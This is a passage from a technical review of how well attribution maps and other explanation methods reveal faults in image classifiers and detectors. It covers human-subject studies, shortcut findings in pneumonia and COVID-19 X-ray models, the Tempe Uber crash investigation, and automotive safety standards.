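A labelled box records where a person says the object is, but nobody has labelled where the detector found its evidence. A high overlap therefore means that a map is plausible, in that it matches what a person would point to, but not necessarily that it shows the detector's evidence. Kuturin and colleagues' results clearly separate these two properties. One of their own fast methods passed the deletion test on both sets of photographs but overlapped the edited regions less than random noise did. The blob in the middle never passed the deletion test but had almost the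 highest overlap, largely because big edits almost have to cover the middle of the picture. On the earlier network, the blob's overlap score rose from 0.31 for small edits to 0.88 for the largest.

Overlap can measure faithfulness if the experimenter controls where the evidence is, which is not the case with ordinary driving data. In the task with the espresso and the baboon, the label depended only on the espresso, so a network with high accuracy had to use that half of the picture. The location of the evidence is less certain in the edited photographs, because the editing tools also changed pixels outside the intended region. For one of the three tools, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside that region.

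### Qualifying a method for one detector

A carmaker that wants to use a map as evidence has to show that the method, with the settings it used, is reliable for its own detector. No single experiment above shows that, but together they suggest a workable way to do it. The carmaker should start by writing down a claim, such as "if the detector relies on something outside the pedestrian, the map will show it". It also has to fix the settings that affect the map, including the target score, the layer, the propagation rules, the baseline and the colour scale.

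Engineers should check the software before they evaluate the method. Kuturin and colleagues found that one well-known method for transformers returned a blank map for every photograph because their software supplied no gradients for the attention weights. Their program also stretched maps over the whole photograph, although the network saw only a central square. Correcting this raised one method's overlap score from 0.40 to 0.49. Many detectors also crop, pad or resize camera frames, so engineers should use a few artificial images to confirm that a bright spot on the map lands on the right pixels. They should also run the random-weight test at this stage, because it quickly rules out methods whose maps don't change when the weights do.

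Planted shortcuts can then test the claim itself. The engineers could train 20 copies of the detector, each with a different shortcut, such as a sticker on a lamp post, a tint in one corner of the frame or a reflective strip on clothing. They would edit images to confirm that each copy uses its shortcut, and train other copies without shortcuts to count false alarms. People who don't know which copies have a shortcut, or what it might be, would then examine the maps. If they find all 20, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that the procedure reveals at least 86% of shortcuts of this kind. The claim covers only shortcuts like the planted ones, which may be easier to see than those a detector picks up by itself.

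The production detector needs its own deletion tests, with several fillings and with noise, edges and a blob in the box as comparisons. The frames should include distant, partly hidden and missed pedestrians in realistic proportions. Leaving out frames on which a method or the detector fails can make the results look much better than they are. When Kuturin and colleagues counted every photograph their network missed as a zero, the overlap score of their best map fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so 500 frames from 50 streets provide much less evidence than 500 frames from 500 streets. Kuturin and colleagues' full collection of 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes, and accounting for this widened the confidence intervals by 5% to 64%.

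Computing time is not the main obstacle. At 70 seconds per image, D-RISE maps for 500 frames take under ten hours on one graphics processor. Testing one detection per frame with three fillings, 20 deletion steps and four maps adds 120,000 detector runs, or about half an hour at 14 milliseconds each. Training the copies with planted shortcuts takes far longer. A carmaker could reasonably keep the results from those copies until it changes the detector's design or training procedure, since they concern a family of similar networks. It should repeat the deletion tests after every retraining, because the same method can pass on one set of weights and fail on the next.

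## Studies of people who use explanations

Even if a map passes deletion tests and reveals planted faults, it affects a safety case only through the people who read it, such as an engineer who decides to retrain the detector or an assessor who accepts a claim. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether reading the map improves their judgement. The most useful experiments include a comparison group that sees no explanation, and count correct answers instead of asking people how well they understood.

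### Predicting the model's next output

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers call this simulatability. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied 15 images in three rounds of five, along with an image classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps.

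One comparison group saw no maps, and the other saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier. The study used three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves and relied on the background, such as snow. Another told apart two plant families by their leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The husky and fox classifiers were wrong on half of the images, so knowing the animals was little help in predicting their answers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the last round. A star marks methods that did significantly better than no map over the whole task.

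| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4* | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3* | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0* | 86.3* | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1* | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1* | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Maps clearly helped people notice that the classifier was using the background. No method helped with the fox task, which was meant to test whether people can understand a good model's failures. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and both kinds of fox have the same body parts. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, and the fox task may differ from the others in other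 ways. If they are right, maps should help an engineer notice a detector's reliance on zebra stripes more than its confusion of pedestrians with cyclists, since both have heads and torsos.

Deletion scores didn't predict which methods would help. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful to participants on the husky and leaf tasks. The deletion test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so this doesn't mean that faithfulness is harmful. But a carmaker can't use a good deletion score as evidence that its engineers will understand the maps.

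Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar test for model-based explanations. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers judged 767 units from nine image classifiers. For each unit, they saw nine images that activated it most and nine that activated it least, and chose which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right less often when the examples were synthetic feature visualizations. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to interpret, and the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade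 old.

The figure of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme images, around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to guessing. This is consistent with the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues that a unit's extreme responses don't determine the ones in between. A pedestrian at dusk may well produce an intermediate response, which an engineer who named the channel from its strongest images may not be able to predict.

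### Judging whether an output is correct

An assessor may also use a map to decide whether to believe a particular output. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, BagNet (which adds up evidence from small patches) and two prototype models.

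| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Given these figures, a reader's approval is almost no evidence that a prediction is right. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts one of its predictions after seeing a Grad-CAM map. With the rates in the table, the probability that the prediction is right is 0.9 × 0.724 / (0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.672), or 90.7%, less than one percentage point higher than without the reader's approval.

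Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to take new information as support for what one already believes. A reader who assumes the box contains a pedestrian sees red on two vertical shapes and takes the shapes for legs. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that researchers are prone to the same error when they judge explanation methods by eye.

However, the experiment can't show how much of this trust the explanations caused, because it had no group without them. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because participants would have had no relevant information without either the label or the explanation. Perhaps people simply tend to answer "correct". *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE's prototype results because HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many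 of these models work.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. They identified BagNet's prediction in only 50.4% of the cases where BagNet was right and 30.0% of those where it was wrong, even though the predicted class is by design the one with the reddest map.

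Participants valued the explanations anyway. For high-risk uses such as driving, they wanted a model without explanations to be, on average, 10.9% more accurate than one with them before they would choose it. An assessor with the same preference could approve the less accurate of two detectors because it comes with maps, even if the maps don't help anyone catch its errors.

### Heatmaps and nearest training examples

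In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people recruited through Prolific whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the confidence score. One group saw no explanation. Of the rest, some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to that of the image being judged. The test used photographs of everyday things from ImageNet, a large image collection, and photographs of dog breeds. A third of the images were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third were adversarial, meaning they had small changes that made the classifier fail.

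| Shown with the label | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Plus Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Plus extremal perturbation (a masking method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Plus heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Plus three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest examples than with Grad-CAM. They did about as well with Grad-CAM as with a heatmap that marked the most noticeable object. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either nearest examples or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

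Few real applications have so many errors, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unaltered images by how often each kind of case occurs. On dog images, automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold was right 81.1% of the time. People shown nearest examples were right 82.9% of the time, while those shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the threshold. So nearest examples helped on ordinary dog images, and the harm came from adversarial ones, where the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the right one and the examples made the wrong label more convincing.

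The same could happen with a detector that labels a shop-window mannequin as a pedestrian. The nearest training images would show real pedestrians in similar poses, because the method searches only the predicted class. Also showing the nearest images from other classes might help, but this study didn't test that.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. The difference is uncertain with so few people. No group of experts saw only the confidence score, so we can't tell whether either explanation helped.

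### A benefit in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues report a much larger benefit in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). Their network is a planner rather than a detector. It receives a list of already detected objects and chooses the car's path. They replaced its last layer with a kind of concept bottleneck, which rates the possible paths using only named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A display in the car showed the concepts to a safety driver on a closed course.

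In one test, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car still braked at the same place. In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The driver became more careful and started self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and only a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

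Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of three such situations to 120 people on Prolific. One group saw the concept explanation, and the other read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first belief from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it.

Several features of the study may explain why it found a benefit when others didn't. A named concept identifies what the planner responded to, which a heatmap doesn't. The task was also easier, because participants had just read an explanation that contradicted the driver's belief, and they didn't have to predict what the car would do in a new scene. The researchers had chosen situations in which the explanation had proved useful. In one of the three situations, they used a version of the network in which the concepts played no part in choosing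 the path.

The researchers left out a fourth situation because the explanation had named the wrong cause of the braking. Participants who saw that explanation still agreed significantly less with the driver than the control group did. People evidently changed their minds whether or not the explanation was right, so the ratings mostly measure how persuasive it was. Wrong explanations could be common in longer use, because on test data "close to another vehicle" was correct in only about 10% of the cases where the network output it. The driver's caution around the cyclist is more direct evidence of a safety benefit, but it comes from a few tests in one experimental car.

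### Radiologists and other clinicians

Medicine has the most evidence from professionals. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. About two thirds of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. The review's total of 861 clinicians appears to include 118 non-experts from one study.

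Clinicians mostly liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that it rose. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance, which means following an automated system even when it is wrong, and just two of those found an improvement. In one of the six, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the test included deliberate errors.

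The larger studies of heatmaps and similar explanations found little or no improvement in decisions:

| Participants and task | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | AI prediction with and without SmoothGrad | Accuracy 88.5% with the map and 87.7% without, not significant |
| 28 clinicians, breast cancer | AI prediction alone and with increasingly detailed explanations | Accuracy fell as detail increased |
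| 45 emergency physicians, chest X-rays of real patients | Diagnosis before and after seeing the AI prediction with Grad-CAM | No change in diagnoses |
| 92 radiologists, 2,760 decisions | AI suggestion with and without heatmaps | No reduction in over-reliance |

Ud Din and colleagues leave the last study out of their main count because its researchers drew the heatmaps by hand. The use of hand-drawn heatmaps makes the result more worrying for a safety case, because it suggests that better explanation methods might not solve the problem. When the neurosurgeons changed their minds after an explanation, 31% of the changes were wrong.

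Smaller studies sometimes report large gains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But a second look alone might have caught some of the errors. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* uses a better design for isolating the effect of explanations. Every participant judges each face twice, and the second time one group sees only the AI's prediction while the other also sees explanations.

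### Review procedures that reduced over-reliance

The two studies that found an improvement both changed the order or form in which clinicians received information. One used a "judicial" procedure, which presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis together. Its ten participants were more accurate than with the usual single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. The other used a "frictional" procedure, which showed 16 participants similar past cases instead of a heatmap laid over the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that both procedures work because they make people compare alternatives.

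An engineering team could adapt both procedures. For each detection under review, one engineer could argue that the detector relied on the pedestrian and another that it relied on the surroundings, using the same map and edited images. Reviewers could also look at similar labelled frames and write down their own judgement before they see the detector's output. The evidence for both procedures comes from 26 people reading medical images, so a carmaker would have to test whether they work on street scenes.

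HIVE's four-way choice is a weaker candidate. Kim and colleagues designed it to reduce the effect of confirmation bias on their measurements, but they didn't test whether people who review outputs this way make better decisions afterwards.

### Crowd workers and safety assessors

More than 4,400 people took part in the five experiments by Colin, Zimmermann, Kim, Nguyen, Kenny and their colleagues. Only 11 of them, all machine-learning researchers, were recruited for their expertise. Nearly everyone else was an online worker who spent a few minutes on the task. None of the experiments measured the judgement of safety engineers or assessors.

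An assessor may do better than a crowd worker, because she knows how detectors fail, has weeks to review a safety case and can ask for another test. She may also do worse if a supplier with a deadline has already shown her 300 reassuring maps. She has to decide whether a general claim about the detector is true, whereas most of these participants judged single images.

Results from students are also inconclusive. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers and radiography students, but it grouped newly qualified radiographers with very experienced ones. All participants also used personal devices instead of clinical screens, which may have reduced the experts' accuracy.

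A carmaker that has already trained copies of its detector with and without planted shortcuts could use them to test its reviewers fairly cheaply. For each copy, two groups of reviewers would decide whether to accept the claim that it relies on the pedestrian. Both groups would have the same time, error tables and ability to edit images, but only one would have maps. If the group with maps accepted fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones, the carmaker would have direct evidence that the maps improve its reviews.

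## Faults found in real models and investigations of deployed systems

Finding a fault that nobody planted is better evidence of an explanation method's practical value than finding a shortcut that researchers planted. Two well-documented cases come from networks that read chest X-rays, and in both, researchers went on to test whether the suspected fault was real. The official investigators of a fatal crash involving an automated car instead relied mainly on recorded data.

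### Hospital cues in pneumonia models

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new images from the same hospitals and on 3,807 images from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

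The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. One possible reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, by hospital system alone, gives an AUC of 0.861. This rule can't separate images from the same system, and when the two systems were tested separately, the network's AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733.

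Zech and colleagues then trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both. Its activation maps were especially bright in the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. On average, nearly three quarters of the 49 regions in a map were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so removing the token would not have removed the cue. Because these maps explain the network trained to identify hospital systems, they show that the pneumonia network could have used the cue, but not that it did.

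An experiment with the training data settled that question. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. Half of each group came from each hospital system, and 5% of each group had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
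| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Whenever the hospital predicted the disease, the networks did better on new images from the hospitals they were trained on, but none of this gain carried over to images from Indiana. The evidence that relying on the hospital made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

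The maps were not used in this proof or in finding another cue. A network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without a single error. When Zech and colleagues looked at the X-rays, they found that the emergency department used a different manufacturer's scanners and that the archive stored the department's images with inverted colours.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 models

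In 2020, many teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such networks rely on. They had to train their own versions because researchers publish instructions for making a model instead of the trained model, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The faults they found are therefore in close copies of published models, not in a product used by a hospital.

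Like the earlier teams, they took their positive and negative images from different places. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, expecting fewer such differences.

DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the dataset it had not been trained on. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for one training set and from 0.992 to 0.76 for the other. Counting only the part above chance level (0.5), the networks lost about 60% and 47% of their performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in labelling did not explain it. Testing on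 outside data revealed a serious fault without any map, but did not show which features were responsible.

To find shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. The researchers describe the method as provably guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and not to others. This claim is too strong, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods of this kind can do no better than guessing how a network responds to changes. At this stage, the researchers only had reason to suspect that the networks relied on the markers.

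A second method used CycleGAN, in which generative networks are trained to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and back. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they must have responded to something the networks changed. But each image contained several changes, so this test couldn't identify which.

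The researchers then edited single features by hand. As a control, they made 1,000 comparable edits with random patches of the same size. The table converts the published outputs into scores between 0 and 1 and the published p-values into counts.

| Edit | Score before | Score after | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the marker from a positive one | 0.000001 | 0.498 | 4 of 1,000 |
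| Positive image gets the marker from a negative one | 0.99995 | 0.988 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | 0.00001 | 0.008 | 4 of 1,000 |

These edits show that the markers and the position of the shoulders affected the output. The positive image still scored high with the wrong marker, so the network was also using other evidence. The figures are for individual images and don't measure how much of the network's overall accuracy came from markers. The evidence about the image borders is weaker because it comes only from the maps and the generated images.

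The shoulder result is the study's best argument for using explanations. Patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both datasets, so a network could use that shortcut and still do well on the outside data. The maps suggested a fault that the outside test could have missed, and the edit confirmed it. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks can recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, but this shows only that those shortcuts were available. Their conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease is plausible, though they didn't measure how much the shortcuts present in both datasets contributed.

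Some shortcuts, such as a difference in sharpness, can affect the whole image, so a bright region on a map is unlikely to reveal them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for them in the data instead. It trains a classifier to respond to one kind of difference and checks whether that classifier can separate the positive images from the negative ones. The paper found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

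### Why published successes don't give a success rate

Researchers also publish maps as reassurance. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* presents Grad-CAM maps of three slices as evidence that its model attends to relevant locations. Nothing suggests that this model was faulty, but three maps can't rule out a shortcut like those in the X-ray models.

Suppose 100 teams each have a network with an unknown shortcut, and all of them inspect maps. Ten teams notice the shortcut and publish it. The other 90 see nothing suspicious, so they publish reassuring maps or none at all. The literature contains ten successes and no known failures, although the method missed 90% of the faults. A carmaker therefore couldn't use even a thousand published successes to estimate how likely maps are to reveal a fault in its own detector. A missed fault becomes known only if somebody finds it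 another way, as when SpRAy revealed the blue padding in aeroplane pictures, which people had overlooked in the individual maps. Experiments with planted shortcuts are more useful for estimating a success rate because the researchers know how many faults there were to find.

### The Tempe crash

One of the clearest successes in driving is the traffic-cone test with Kenny and colleagues' experimental car, but it was on a closed course. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published a detailed reconstruction of a crash on a public road.

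On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car's automated driving system had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
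|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

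The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it ignored those positions whenever the class changed. A single position isn't enough to calculate a speed or a direction, so the system either treated the woman as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects of her new class normally do. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but she was walking across the road towards the car's path.

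The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had included because it was worried about false alarms. By the end of that second, braking within the permitted limit could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce a collision's severity. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

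The changing classifications were only part of the cause. The safety operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

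Investigators reconstructed the sequence from the driving system's logs, which recorded each classification, predicted path and planned action with its time. Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request. The NTSB checked the car's recorded motion against Volvo's separate data modules and found the two consistent. The Volvo modules did not record how Uber's system had classified the woman, so investigators relied on Uber's own data for that part of the sequence.

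Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. According to the company, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is similar to a counterfactual explanation, but it changes the software instead of the scene. The new version contained many other changes, so the result doesn't show that keeping the earlier positions would have been enough. To test that, Uber would have had to run the old software with only that rule changed.

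The Vehicle Automation Report contains no attribution map or concept analysis. Neither would have revealed the main design fault, because the rule that discarded earlier positions was outside the classifier. The step that removes duplicate boxes in an ordinary detector is also outside the classifier. An attribution method might have helped explain why the classes kept changing, which the report explains only partly. According to the report, because the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. But the report also describes how the system could predict a path for someone it continually classified as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so the lack of a crosswalk can't be the whole explanation. Investigators could have deleted the lidar points on the bicycle, much as OccAM does with groups of points, and checked whether the class became stable.

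### What investigators, regulators and courts need

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, ask which explanations different groups need and when. A regulator decides whether to approve a system before deployment, so it needs global explanations of the model and the training data. An accident investigator needs a local explanation of the output involved in the accident, and a global explanation to help her recommend how to prevent similar accidents. Courts, which have to determine who is liable, may also want both kinds, for instance to find out whether a harmful output was part of a systematic pattern.

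McDermid and colleagues suggest a method based on Shapley values, or counterfactuals, for the investigator's local explanation. For the global one, their suggestions include permutation feature importance, which shuffles one input feature's values across a dataset and measures how much worse the model performs. This works well for a table of patient data, where each column has a meaning. Shuffling a single pixel across thousands of street scenes would reveal very little, so an investigator of a camera-based detector would have to shuffle something larger, such as the background. The researchers present their list as illustrative. They based it on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies of what these groups need.

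The Tempe investigation suggests that the stored data matter at least as much as the choice of explanation method. Investigators could write a timeline from the logged classes and paths, but running the detector again or computing a saliency map also requires the raw sensor data and the exact software version with its weights. If a car keeps only its list of detections, nobody can later test whether a bicycle, a shadow or a dirty lens caused the wrong class. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during the drive would be useful to drivers of automated cars, and they suggest that a powerful but opaque network may be justifiable if people can still analyse it after an incident. That condition is met only if the car stores the data the analysis needs.

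A court also has to judge whether people acted reasonably, and McDermid and colleagues stress that explanation methods can't provide the reasons needed for that judgment. A method can describe how strongly a feature influenced an output, but the feature has that influence because of decisions made by the people who chose the data and trained the model. In the Tempe case, even if a perfect map of feature influence had shown that the bicycle's frame made the system classify the woman as a vehicle, it could not have shown whether Uber was justified in suppressing emergency braking for a full second on a public road.

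## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Standards and regulations set out what a maker has to show about a system in advance, whereas investigators and courts examine it after something has gone wrong. The requirements mostly describe outcomes and leave the method to the maker, as Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Type Before Quality*. A carmaker therefore has to work out whether an attribution map or a concept analysis would help meet a requirement.

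The documents also differ in how binding they are. Standards from ISO, the international standards organization, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Anyone who claims to follow a standard must comply with its "shall" sentences, which are called normative. Annexes marked "informative" only give advice.

### Standards for road vehicles

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers hazards in fault-free systems. It requires the maker to identify the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to harm, and to evaluate the risk. It also distinguishes known from unknown scenarios. If an attribution map leads an engineer to discover that the pedestrian detector relies on zebra stripes, a person crossing on bare asphalt becomes a known triggering condition. But the engineer could have found the same weakness by counting the people the detector missed on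 and off crossings, and Priyadershi and colleagues cite no clause of the standard that favours either method.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), deals specifically with AI. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the latter being the standard on hardware and software faults. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among experts than a full international standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision (stage 90.92) since 10 February 2026, so its clauses may change.

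Priyadershi and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 codifies explainability as a safety-related property, citing Annex D. ISO marks that annex as informative, so it doesn't oblige anyone to explain a detector's outputs. The requirements on safety analysis are stronger. Clause 6.7.1 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or functional insufficiency, leading to an AI error that can spread through the system. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require the maker to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in that chain.

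A maker can do this without any of the explanation methods described so far. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm list suitable techniques in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. These include fault trees, which engineers draw by reasoning backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and Bayesian networks, which link events by probabilities. In their example, a car wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road beside a motorway. They drew a tree of possible causes, and one branch led to a problem in what the network had learned. An explanation method could supply evidence for such a branch, but engineers still have to build the tree.

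Explanations could more clearly serve as evidence for other normative requirements. Hawkins (2025), of the University of York, sets out many of these in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI. One is that verification has to provide confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality and properties". A pedestrian detector that depends on stripes has a property its makers did not intend, so results from a reliable method for finding shortcuts would be relevant evidence for this requirement.

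Hawkins's worked example takes a different approach to a network that must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. He translates this requirement into a minimum of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, under specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. The evidence includes checks on a collection of about 52,000 images, tests on separate data, and a robustness analysis in which the chosen model stays above 0.90 until the added haze reaches a level of 0.5. None of these steps explains a detection. The example doesn't prove that explanations are unnecessary, because it covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800. It does show how a specialist in safety cases would start without them.

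Hawkins is also the first author of AMLAS, guidance on the assurance of machine learning that the University of York published in 2021. It takes developers through six stages, from defining the system's scope to putting it into operation. AMLAS has no legal force, but a maker can choose to base a safety case on it. Priyadershi and colleagues cite it in support of cause-and-effect chains, monitoring during operation and locating faults afterwards. They cite whole stages rather than particular requirements, which is weaker support than a numbered clause would be.

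Claims that a method satisfies a standard need checking against the standard. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams Toward SOTIF-Compliant Perception* (2026) proposes a measure for cameras that record changes in brightness, and claims that this measure meets the explainability requirements of clause 6.3 of ISO/PAS 8800. But according to ISO's table of contents, clause 6.3 covers how the levels of description in three standards correspond.

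### A general guide to explainability

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (TS 6254, September 2025) deals only with explanations and applies to AI in any industry. This technical specification offers guidance, with a list of methods that it calls non-exhaustive. It sorts post hoc methods into local and global ones.

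TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Taken literally, this requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. An unfaithful map doesn't meet the definition, and neither does a faithful list of 91 relevant channels if the assessor can't make sense of it.

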